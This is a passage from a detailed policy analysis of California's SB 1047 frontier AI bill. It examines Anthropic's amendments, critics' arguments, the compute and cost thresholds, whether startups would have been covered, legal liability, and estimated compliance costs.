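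Anthropic wanted companies to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, without the state dictating its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic said it would accept this, though a laptop maker would not, because a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, while a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help.

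Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's proposed changes. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the uniform pricing requirement, and replaced confidential filings with published protocols. They also made the quality of a protocol evidence of whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had suggested a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and the bill adopted only the $10 million figure. The final text did not include Anthropic's proposal that the agency be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Wiener also kept the rule that cloud companies must identify large customers, the catch-all category of critical harm, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days.

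In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He said that the bill would mostly affect large developers and his earlier worries about innovation had greatly diminished. He also pointed out that some companies still had no safety protocol, and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs.

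Amodei's main reservations were that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to check compliance with every part of the bill, including its general duty of care. He also thought the bill's supporters had brought some of the opposition on themselves by paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

Anthropic's judgment is worth taking seriously because the company expected to bear the costs and had tried something similar. But it also had an interest in the outcome, because it already had a safety protocol and the law would require its competitors to write one.

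### The opponents after August

Anthropic changed its position, but OpenAI, NVCA and the R Street Institute's coalition all opposed the amended bill. The August amendments did not address the coalition's objection to regulating the development of models, and could not have done so without fundamentally changing SB 1047.

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, gave the fullest response to the amendments in a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, written for the House Science Committee Democrats. They praised the "great improvements", especially the public reporting requirements, but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They stood by Lofgren's earlier arguments that testing was immature and that the bill would put pressure on developers to keep their models closed. They also argued that the bill would do little about weapons, since a developer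 in another state could publish a dangerous model and Californians could download it. They thought federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would work better.

Supporters repeatedly said that only a few large firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that those firms could then shape the rules to protect their own position, and suggested finding ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements. Andreessen Horowitz made the investors' main complaint, that the bill would reach small firms at all, so moving the thresholds could not have satisfied both sides.

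### What supporters thought they had lost

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely and supported it, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change he regretted most was the "and" added between the two thresholds in June. The estimate of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 operations comes from his post, which credits it to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mowshowitz pointed out that once the price fell below $100 million, the compute threshold would stop mattering, and a company could train a stronger model every year without being covered. The bill's reach would therefore shrink as the technology improved, instead of growing as it would have under the spring drafts. He didn't expect much practical damage, because he thought the most capable models would soon cost well over $100 million anyway. He welcomed the new limits on responsibility for fine-tuned models, having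 suggested something similar.

*Guide to SB 1047* treats the August amendments as a mixture of real improvements and compromises. It calls reasonable care a more relaxed standard, but concludes that SB 1047 is "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

Bruna de Castro e Silva, a governance specialist at the AI company Saidot, blamed Anthropic for watering the bill down, in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's AI regulation*. She said the company had shifted attention away from strict testing and oversight before release. Her criticism describes Anthropic's requests more accurately than the final bill, which still required testing before release and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

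The bigger loss was the attorney general's power to fine a developer that neglected its protocol without causing harm or an imminent threat. Such a developer could still have faced a court order and bad publicity.

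## Would startups have been covered?

Under the final bill, a small new company would almost certainly not have counted as a developer, but a few very large venture-funded companies would have. Andreessen Horowitz argued that startups would be affected in a letter of 2 August 2024, which responded to the 3 July version of the bill. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, that anyone who modified a covered model would come under the law, and that growth in computing would soon bring in many more companies.

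### The size of a covered run

Researchers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens it trains on, and then by six. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust that weight. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and only those active weights count.

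DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test case because its developer published the figures. The model has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, and DeepSeek reported that the model was roughly as good as the leading closed models of the time.

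Converting operations into dollars requires two more assumptions, a chip's actual speed and its hourly price. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, can perform just under 10^15 operations a second at a precision developers commonly use. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable guess for a real training run. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A company with 1,000 of these chips would need about eight years to finish, and a company with 100,000 would need about a month.

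The $2 price is an assumption, but DeepSeek assumed the same price for the H800, a version of the chip made for China. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and a cost of about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The method above gives 2.3 million hours and $4.6 million, about 17% too low, which is close enough when the threshold is thirty times higher.

The table applies the method to other training runs, using compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models. It shows what renting the computing would have cost at $2 an hour, not what the companies paid.

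| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 405 billion weights on 200,000 tokens | 4.9 × 10^17 | 0.3 | Under $1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 million | $30 million |
| **The bill's threshold for fine-tuning** | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $42 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27 million | $53 million |
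| **The bill's threshold for new models** | 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 320 million | $650 million |

If the price fell below about $1.43 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and would not be covered, so the dollar floor would be the stricter condition. Mowshowitz cited an early 2024 estimate by Jack Clark that put the cost of such a run as low as $70 million, so the floor may already have been stricter when legislators added it. The exact price hardly matters for startups, because a new model was covered only if it met both conditions, which always required more than $100 million of computing.

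### Money raised and money spent

As evidence that startups routinely spent this much, Ramaswamy said that many of them, including several in his firm's portfolio, had received "well over $100 million from investors" to pay for training. But a company that raises $100 million doesn't spend it all on one training run. It also has to pay its staff, run its product, try experiments that fail and train the next model. The bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model and left out the cost of data, which Ramaswamy had also mentioned.

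Inflection AI announced in June 2023 that it had raised $1.3 billion. According to Epoch, the company reported using 10^25 operations to train its next large model, Inflection-2, a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. At $2 per GPU-hour, that training would have cost about $14 million, or about 1% of the money raised.

Anthropic's costs are even stronger evidence against Ramaswamy's claim. Epoch quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, also cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If one of the world's best-funded AI companies could train its leading models for less than $100 million, early-stage startups were not routinely spending more.

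The firm may have had a different kind of company in mind. Ramaswamy cited an article headlined "Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year" to show that well-funded startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. OpenAI was a startup in the investors' sense, and the bill would probably have covered its future models, but most people don't picture a company like OpenAI when they hear that a law will crush startups.

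Anjney Midha, the general partner at the firm who attacked the bill in a June interview, had a different objection. He said nobody had settled whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries or earlier training runs. He was wrong about salaries, because the amendments of 5 June, made two weeks before the interview and quoted by Mowshowitz, based the cost on the "average market prices of cloud compute".

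He had a better point about earlier runs. The bill covered a model "trained using" a certain amount of computing, but did not specify whether that included abandoned runs, small experiments or using another model to generate training data. This didn't matter for a company well below the threshold, but it did for one that spent $80 million on its final run and $40 million on experiments, though the bill let the company make its own reasonable assessment of the cost.

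Ramaswamy also complained that a developer could not know before training whether a model would be covered, so every developer would have to prepare for a shutdown. Under the July text, this was mostly wrong. Developers plan large runs in advance because they have to reserve the chips, and the bill calculated cost using prices at the start of training. A developer could multiply the planned chip-hours by the price and see how close the run was to the threshold. It could be surprised only if it extended a run that was already close.

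### Modifying someone else's model

Ramaswamy claimed that the law would reach anyone who modified a covered model "in any way." This was potentially the most alarming claim for startups, because far more of them adapt other companies' models than train large ones. He based it on the definition of a covered model derivative, which in the July text included copies with changes other than fine-tuning, such as a copy connected to a search tool. He was right that the definition set no minimum amount of compute or money for these copies.

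But the bill put its safety duties on developers. The July text defined a developer as anyone who performed the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuned one with enough computing to create a new covered model. A startup that connected a covered model to its customer database would have made a derivative without becoming a developer. The lack of a minimum for derivatives did matter to the company that had trained the original model, because its responsibilities extended to more copies. Foley & Lardner (2024) also described the July draft's ban on releasing dangerous models and derivatives as a restriction on developers.

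Ramaswamy was also right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but it did set a minimum amount of computing, 3 × 10^25 operations. To use that much on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, a company would have to train it on about 12 trillion tokens. The Assembly committee estimated that a model's behavior starts to change after training on 200,000 tokens, which is about twenty minutes' work for one chip. Even a startup that spent $1 million on fine-tuning would have used only about one-fortieth of the minimum.

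The fine-tuning rule also required the original model to be a covered one. Among the models for which Epoch had an estimate by mid-2025, none that the public could download had used more than 10^26 operations in training. Llama 3.1 405B had used 3.8 × 10^25, so it would not have been covered, and a startup that fine-tuned it would not have triggered the rule however much it spent.

### Growth in computing

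Ramaswamy's argument about growth started from the wrong threshold. He wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch. The threshold for training from scratch was 10^26 operations, which none of them reached. Epoch later estimated that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is below even the fine-tuning threshold.

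He also pointed out that the number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations had grown from fewer than ten in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, though such models could have used as little as a thousandth of the compute required for the bill to cover them. From the fourfold annual growth in training compute, he concluded that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year, but as far as Epoch's data show, no models were large enough to be covered at the time.

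The letter also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little rise in cost. Ramaswamy thought this made it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. Moore's law would have had the opposite effect, since $100 million would have paid for a larger uncovered model every year. That sum buys about 7 × 10^25 operations at $2 per GPU-hour, 1.4 × 10^26 at $1, and 2.8 × 10^26 at 50 cents.

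His historical comparison has the same problem. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, and a modern phone would exceed that limit. This is a good reason not to set a permanent threshold based only on the number of operations. But the export limit he described depended only on speed, whereas the bill exempted new models if the computing used to train them cost $100 million or less.

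Bigger budgets could have brought more companies under the bill. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that investment in the hardware for the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year. Ramaswamy was therefore right to expect more covered models, but they would come from companies that could spend more than $100 million on one model.

### The April draft

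The prediction that startups would be covered was much stronger in the spring, when the bill had no minimum training cost. The bill would then have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and as algorithms improved, cheaper and cheaper models would have reached that level.

DeepSeek-V3 gives an idea of how quickly that could have happened. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4o, about twelve times what DeepSeek used for V3, and DeepSeek reported that the two models performed similarly on many tests. If another company found the same saving on the model described in the April draft, it would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. Many venture-funded startups could afford that. The comparison is rough because Epoch inferred the GPT-4o figure from the model's test scores,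 a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it against known cases.

The test would also have been awkward to apply. The first model in Epoch's dataset above 10^26 operations came out in February 2025, so developers would probably have had to compare their own models with a hypothetical 2024 model.

Mowshowitz thought the exemption for models weaker than the leading safe ones would have spared companies that the bill didn't need to cover. But if the leading models became too dangerous for anyone to certify as safe, a startup with a weaker model would have had to show that its own model was safe.

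By the time Midha and Y Combinator's founders spoke up in the second half of June, the performance test had gone.

### What the state could have changed

Startups also had to worry that the thresholds might change from 2027, when a state body could begin to adjust them. Under the July text, this body was the proposed Frontier Model Division. It could not have changed the $100 million floor for new models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that only "future legislative action" could do that.

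The July text had no such floor for fine-tuned models, so the Division could have set their compute threshold at any level. At 10^21 operations, for example, a company that spent about $1,400 on fine-tuning a covered model would have become a developer. According to the committee's summary of the June version, the updated definition had to reflect technical developments and accepted standards, and apply to the models posing the greatest risk. Ramaswamy's objection that the bill put no "requirements or guardrails" on this power was therefore too strong, at least for that version. A court might well have thrown out a threshold of 10^21. But the instructions were loose, and a startup planning for 2027 had good reason to prefer a number written into the law. This was the firm's best argument about coverage, and the $10 million floor added in August addressed most of it.

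The final text, reproduced in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gave the power to set new thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, with more detailed guidance on how to use it. The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into covered models found reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm, any similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community. The Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the new thresholds, could not include anyone with a financial interest in a company it regulated. If the agency missed its deadline of 1 January 2027, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

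The agency's instructions became looser in one respect. The June version targeted models that posed the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harm, while the final text targeted those that posed a "significant risk". This change would have made it easier for the agency to lower the thresholds.

The agency could not change the dollar floors, which limited the effect of lowering the compute thresholds. If a hostile agency had lowered both thresholds as far as it liked, then at $2 an hour the bill would have covered new models above about 7 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, a reduction of just under 30%. At $1 an hour, the change would not have affected new models, because $100 million would buy more than 10^26 operations.

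The agency had more freedom over the fine-tuning minimum, which it could have reduced from about $42 million of computing to $10 million. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, more than twice what DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. A company that spent $15 million on fine-tuning a covered model could thus have had no duties in 2026 but counted as a developer in 2027. That company might be a startup that builds on other firms' models, though few such startups spend $15 million on a single fine-tuning run.

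Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face predicted that startups and universities would soon exceed the thresholds, but they did so before the bill set a minimum for fine-tuning. To exceed the threshold for new models, a university would have had to use more than $100 million worth of computing to train a single model.

### Duties for companies that were not developers

Supporters' frequent claim that startups below the thresholds had no obligations was true only of the safety duties. The final bill put some lesser duties on other companies, and a few of those could have been startups.

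One group was the contractors and subcontractors of covered developers. For example, a ten-person company that tested models for OpenAI could not legally have stopped its employees from reporting a dangerous model to the attorney general, or punished them for doing so. Earlier drafts would have required more of contractors, but Calvin explains that the August amendments let them rely on the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own.

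The other group was companies that rent out computing. The bill would have required them to identify certain customers if they ran a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed used above. A cluster half that size might also have qualified, because the bill did not specify a numerical precision and chips run faster at lower precision. Some venture-funded cloud companies could have been affected, but no company with a cluster like this is small. Their customers would have had to answer questions only if they used enough computing to train a covered model.

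### Who has crossed the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold for new models. Epoch's estimates put only two above the threshold. One was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The other was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch calls this estimate speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

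Other models may also have crossed the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because it can't reliably infer their compute from test scores. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, but by less than the method's typical error. The likely candidates all came from a few companies with enormous computing power.

xAI is the best case for Andreessen Horowitz's side of the argument. It was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, and investors had paid for its growth. A startup really did train the first model known to exceed the threshold. But xAI was new without being small. The computing for Grok-3 would have cost about $650 million at $2 an hour, well above the dollar floor at any plausible price. Anthropic and OpenAI were startups in the same sense, as companies that had grown on investors' money. Neither Grok-3 nor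 Claude Opus 4 came from a small company or from one that mainly adapted other firms' models.

Some younger companies were closer to the bill's thresholds than most. Epoch estimates that the French startup Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 with about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. A run five times as large could have brought Mistral under the bill, if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Critics who worried about companies like this had a reasonable case that the bill would reach the next tier of developers as well as the largest ones. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), summarizing the bill for clients after the Assembly vote, judged it "less likely to impact AI startups, at least in the near term".

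Epoch's 2025 forecast suggests that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow rapidly. Its central projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The slower scenario gave about 10 by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030, and the faster one gave about 80 and 528. Epoch concluded that a regulator using a compute threshold would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

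These figures are not a forecast of how many companies SB 1047 would have regulated, because one company can train several of the models and Epoch counted them by compute alone. If the price of computing keeps falling, some models trained in 2030 with a little over 10^26 operations will cost much less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered them. On the other hand, Epoch did not separately count further training of existing models. Under the bill, a company that did enough further training on a covered model would have created another covered model, and would have become a developer itself if the original belonged to someone else.

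## What legal risk and cost would a covered company have faced?

The prediction of jail time alarmed founders most. Y Combinator's letter of June 2024 falsely claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. But critics could fairly object that officers of a covered company would have had to swear to statements about risk that nobody in 2024 could make with much confidence.

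### Perjury

The 5 June draft, as marked up by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required sworn statements at several points. A developer that wanted the limited duty exemption, which excused a model from most of the bill's duties, had to swear to its reasons before training. A developer without the exemption had to test the finished model, submit a sworn certification with its methods and results, and then certify its compliance every year.

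Later that month, the committee abolished the exemption, along with a clause protecting developers who claimed it in good faith, discovered their mistake and reported it. The July text kept two sworn certifications, one within 30 days of a model's release and one every year while it remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification. At a small company, that might well be a founder. It had to describe the critical harms the model could reasonably cause, assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had checked that the company was complying.

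California's Penal Code defines perjury as willfully stating, under oath or under penalty of perjury, something important that the speaker knows to be false. The sentence is two to four years. Flatly asserting something the speaker doesn't know to be true counts as stating a known falsehood, but an honest belief is a defense even if it is mistaken.

Suppose a chief technology officer certifies in March that her company's model gave no serious help with weapons in testing, and in September a criminal finds a way around the safeguards. She has not committed perjury, because she believed the statement when she signed it. If the model had given serious help in the March tests and she swore that it hadn't, she could go to prison for lying about the results. Wiener wrote in his reply to the investors that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury. Lovely, in *Lies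 and deception*, called the founders' claim "flatly untrue".

Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower argument in its August letter. Ramaswamy, who signed it, conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He worried that officers would have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might face charges for omitting a dire consequence, however unlikely.

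The part about unlikely consequences was wrong, because the certification covered only harms that the model could "reasonably" cause, and a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false. The rest was arguable. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so an officer who certified compliance would in effect have sworn that the released model posed no such risk. If two engineers had emailed her to warn that it did, a prosecutor could have used the emails to argue that she knew her statement was false. A conviction would have been unlikely if she had sensible reasons for disagreeing, but a criminal investigation is unpleasant and expensive even for people who are never charged.

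Ramaswamy also wrote that software developers had never had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before releasing it. The July text wouldn't have required this either, because both certifications were due after release. His description fit the exemption in the earlier drafts.

He argued more convincingly that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications less informative. He cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Attaching a criminal penalty to a risk assessment seems likely to have the effect he described, though it would mainly harm the officials who had to read the assessments.

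After the August amendments removed the perjury clause, the bill did not create or expand any crime, though an officer who knowingly filed a false statement could still have faced prosecution under existing law.

### Negligence before the bill

Developers could already be sued for negligence under California's Civil Code, which makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. To win, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Wiener pointed out that this law applies to developers of every size and lets any injured person sue, whereas his bill let only the attorney general sue.

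Ramaswamy replied that existing liability is limited because contracts govern most software use. He cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 case in which the California Supreme Court barred a negligence claim for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. His argument holds for a customer who loses money because a chatbot gave bad advice, but it mostly doesn't apply to the harms in SB 1047. People killed by a biological weapon never signed the developer's terms of service, and their families would be suing over deaths. The rule matters more for cyberattacks, where much of the damage may be lost business. California courts often refuse to award damages for such losses in negligence cases, even when the parties have no contract.

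Causation would have been a bigger obstacle for victims. They would have had to connect a developer's carelessness to an attack that someone else planned and carried out, often without knowing what tests the company had run. SB 1047 would have made it easier to learn about those tests by requiring developers to keep detailed records and publish their protocols.

Victims might also have used a violation of the bill in an ordinary negligence case. The bill gave them no new right to sue, but it left their existing rights alone. Under California's Evidence Code, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent that type of injury. Wiener's description of the new liability as "profoundly smaller" than existing liability leaves this out.

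### What the attorney general could have won

The July text and the final text, as reproduced by AGORA, offered nearly the same remedies but set different conditions for them.

| Remedy | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil penalty** of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30% | Any violation from 2026 | Violations from 2026 that cause injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety |
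| **Court order** to change or stop a model | Only if the model had caused such harm or posed such a threat | No condition in the bill, so ordinary rules apply |
| **Damages**, including punitive damages | No stated condition | No stated condition |
| **Attorney's fees** | No stated condition | No stated condition |

Wiener told the two investment firms on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected testing or precautions and "a catastrophe then occurs". This was wrong, because the bill's draft that day let the attorney general sue over any violation and did not require harm for penalties. Two days later, the legislature amended the enforcement section to make every failure to comply unlawful. The bill still required developers to publish a uniform price list at the time, so a company could have owed millions of dollars for failing to do so. The law firm Orrick's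 summary, *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), also describes penalties and damages as generally available, and only the modification, shutdown or deletion of models as reserved for "special cases".

The final bill came closer to Wiener's description but still didn't match it. A violation that injured one person or damaged a single building could have led to a penalty, and the attorney general could have sought a court order before anyone was hurt. Wiener's inaccurate description appeared in a letter that accused other people of misrepresenting the bill.

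A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so its developer would have risked a penalty of at most $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one, apart from damages and legal fees. For a run the size of Grok-3, which costs about $650 million, the maximums would have been $65 million and $195 million. A court could have set lower penalties. The bill did not explain when a violation counted as "subsequent". If a court treated three failures in the same case as one first violation and two later ones, the developer of the $140 million model could have owed up to $98 million.

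The penalty formula was also unclear for companies that fine-tuned someone else's model. It was based on the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model", which might or might not include the original training. If a company spent $50 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $140 million to train, a first violation could have cost it up to $5 million if only the fine-tuning counted, or up to $19 million if the original training counted too.

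Cloud companies faced less risk under the final bill. The July text applied the percentage formula to them as well, but the final version replaced it with caps of $50,000 for a first failure to check a customer, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations.

The bill set no limit on damages. If a court held a developer responsible for $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, that would be about 36 times the maximum penalty for a first violation on the $140 million run. Damages that large could bankrupt a company, but developers already faced much of this risk under negligence law. The bill mainly added the state government, with its resources, as a possible plaintiff.

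Two other provisions would have made liability harder to avoid. A developer could not have used a contract to waive liability for violating the bill, or to shift it to customers as a condition of using the model. This would have protected startups that built on other companies' models from paying for those companies' violations. Courts could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, for example by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no assets, and the structure would have prevented the state from collecting. This provision would not have made ordinary founders personally responsible for their company's debts.

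### What counts as reasonable

The investors also complained that the bill was vague, but some of their examples were weak. Ramaswamy objected that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments", and might cover ordinary tools. The definition hardly mattered, because nobody spends $100 million on computing to train an ordinary tool.

"Reasonable assurance" was a better target. The July text explained only that it did not mean certainty. The final bill used "reasonable care" instead, and listed what courts should consider when deciding whether a developer had taken it:

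- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how carefully the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. They gave a developer a good idea of how to behave, but not of when a model was safe enough to release. In negligence cases, courts generally weigh the likelihood and seriousness of a harm against the burden of preventing it. If releasing a model creates a one in 1,000 chance of $500 million in damage, the expected damage is $500,000, so a $2 million safeguard that would remove the danger isn't worth it on money alone. If the chance is one in 100, the expected damage is $5 million, and leaving out the safeguard looks careless. No test available in 2024 could reliably distinguish between those probabilities, so Zoe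 Lofgren's objection that the science was immature was reasonable, and it wasn't adequately answered.

The August amendments improved the wording of the release ban. The July text prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". This shifted the question from what a model might be capable of in the worst conditions to what was likely to happen, but the developer still had to judge how much risk was unreasonable.

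The timetable added to the uncertainty. Annual audits and penalties would have begun in January 2026, but the state's safety guidance and its rules for auditors weren't due until January 2027. For up to a year, auditors would have had to check compliance with a general duty of care without state rules on how to do it. An amendment made this problem worse by moving the start of audits up from 2028.

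In the meantime, developers had to consider industry practice and guidance from federal bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Several members of Congress told Newsom that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the institute that didn't exist yet. Lovely quotes Sunny Gandhi, whom he describes as a cosponsor of the bill, as replying that the guidance did exist and that the bill didn't require anyone to follow it. Gandhi was right about the requirement, since developers only had to consider the guidance. The institute had also published a general framework for identifying and managing AI risks in January 2023, but it didn't specify which test results should stop a release.

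Other industries face the same kind of uncertainty. Doctors and carmakers can be negligent without breaking any precise rule, and courts settle the details case by case. AI developers already faced this under existing law, but SB 1047 would also have required them to decide what was reasonable before any accident, and then defend that decision to an auditor and possibly a judge. Ramaswamy suggested that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague, especially because it attached criminal penalties. Removing the perjury clause took away the strongest part of that argument.

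### Losing access to a model

As Ramaswamy warned, a startup with no duties under the bill could still have suffered if the state shut down the model its product depended on. The attorney general would have needed a court order to shut a model down.

Under the July text, a court could shut down a model only if the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These conditions were much looser than the definition of critical harm. Property damage had no minimum value, and the text didn't require the harm to result from the developer's violation. A court could technically have shut down a popular model after a violation if the model had also played a part in a theft unrelated to that violation.

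Under the final text, the ordinary rules for injunctions would have applied instead. A judge would normally consider how much an order would hurt other people, including paying customers, and could choose a milder order, such as one to fix a safeguard. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. This would have helped a hospital or a power company more than a startup using the model to write marketing emails.

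The published protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down, so customers would have had some warning of what could end their access. A cautious startup could also have arranged to switch to another company's model, but one that had spent months adapting its product to a single model could have lost customers during the switch. The risk was small, and it would have been greatest when the model was dangerous enough that a court wanted it stopped at once.

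### What compliance might have cost

The Assembly privacy committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". It cited the $100 million threshold, the similarity between the required risk assessments and what developers already claimed to do, and the limits on the shutdown duty. These are good reasons to think that covered companies could afford to comply, but the committee didn't estimate the cost. Ramaswamy predicted that startups would need expensive outside lawyers, but didn't give a figure either.

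Besides the protocol, tests, audits and incident reports, developers would have had to keep their test records for as long as a model was available, plus five years. They would also have needed to give employees an anonymous way to report safety concerns, update whoever raised each concern monthly, and keep the records for seven years. International companies would have faced some extra legal work because many of the bill's definitions differed from those in the European Union's AI Act, according to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*.

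The table below gives a rough sense of whether these costs would have mattered by comparing two imaginary compliance programs. The figures are assumptions, not published costs. The lean program has five employees at $400,000 each and spends $1 million a year on auditors and lawyers, plus 1% of the training run's cost on testing. The heavy program has 20 employees at $500,000 each and spends $4 million a year on auditors and lawyers, plus 3% on testing.

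| Cost of the covered run | Lean program | Heavy program |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million of fine-tuning | $3.2 million (21%) | $14.5 million (96%) |
| $42 million of fine-tuning | $3.4 million (8%) | $15.3 million (36%) |
| $140 million of training | $4.4 million (3%) | $18.2 million (13%) |
| $650 million of training | $9.5 million (1.5%) | $33.5 million (5%) |

The case in the first row could have occurred only in 2027 or later, and only if the state had lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning. The second row describes a run at the bill's original threshold.

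For a company training its own covered model, even the heavy program would have cost much less than the computing. A small firm subject to the fine-tuning rule might have been able to afford the lean program, but the heavy one would have cost almost as much as its fine-tuning run in the first row and more than a third as much in the second.

These are total costs, and the extra cost would have been lower for a company like Anthropic, which already had a safety protocol and people working on it. But the table leaves out cybersecurity. The bill required reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers, including foreign intelligence services, and that takes more than a few extra employees. Security could easily have been a new company's largest expense, although a company with a $140 million model has good reasons to protect it from theft even without a law.

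The table also compares a year of compliance with a single training run. A company that kept a model on sale for three years would have paid for three audits, while one with several covered models could have used many of the same staff for all of them.

### Would large companies have gained?

Ramaswamy argued that compliance costs would handicap startups and help big technology companies, which already had "armies of lawyers". The arithmetic supports him for covered companies, since writing a protocol for a $140 million model takes about as much work as writing one for a $650 million model, and the smaller developer therefore spends a larger share of its budget on it. The penalties didn't put smaller developers at the same disadvantage, because they rose with the cost of training.

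The standard of care could also have favored large companies. Courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of others that had similarly powerful models, which in practice meant companies like Google and OpenAI. A newcomer with six safety researchers would have had trouble matching them, though it could have saved some work by borrowing from their published protocols.

Companies below the thresholds would have had none of these costs. A startup that trained a $20 million model would have gained a small advantage over Google, because only Google would have had to pay for audits. A startup that built on a covered model would also have avoided the costs, unless the model's developer passed them on through higher prices. A developer with $1 billion in sales could have recovered $4.4 million of compliance costs by raising prices less than half a percent.

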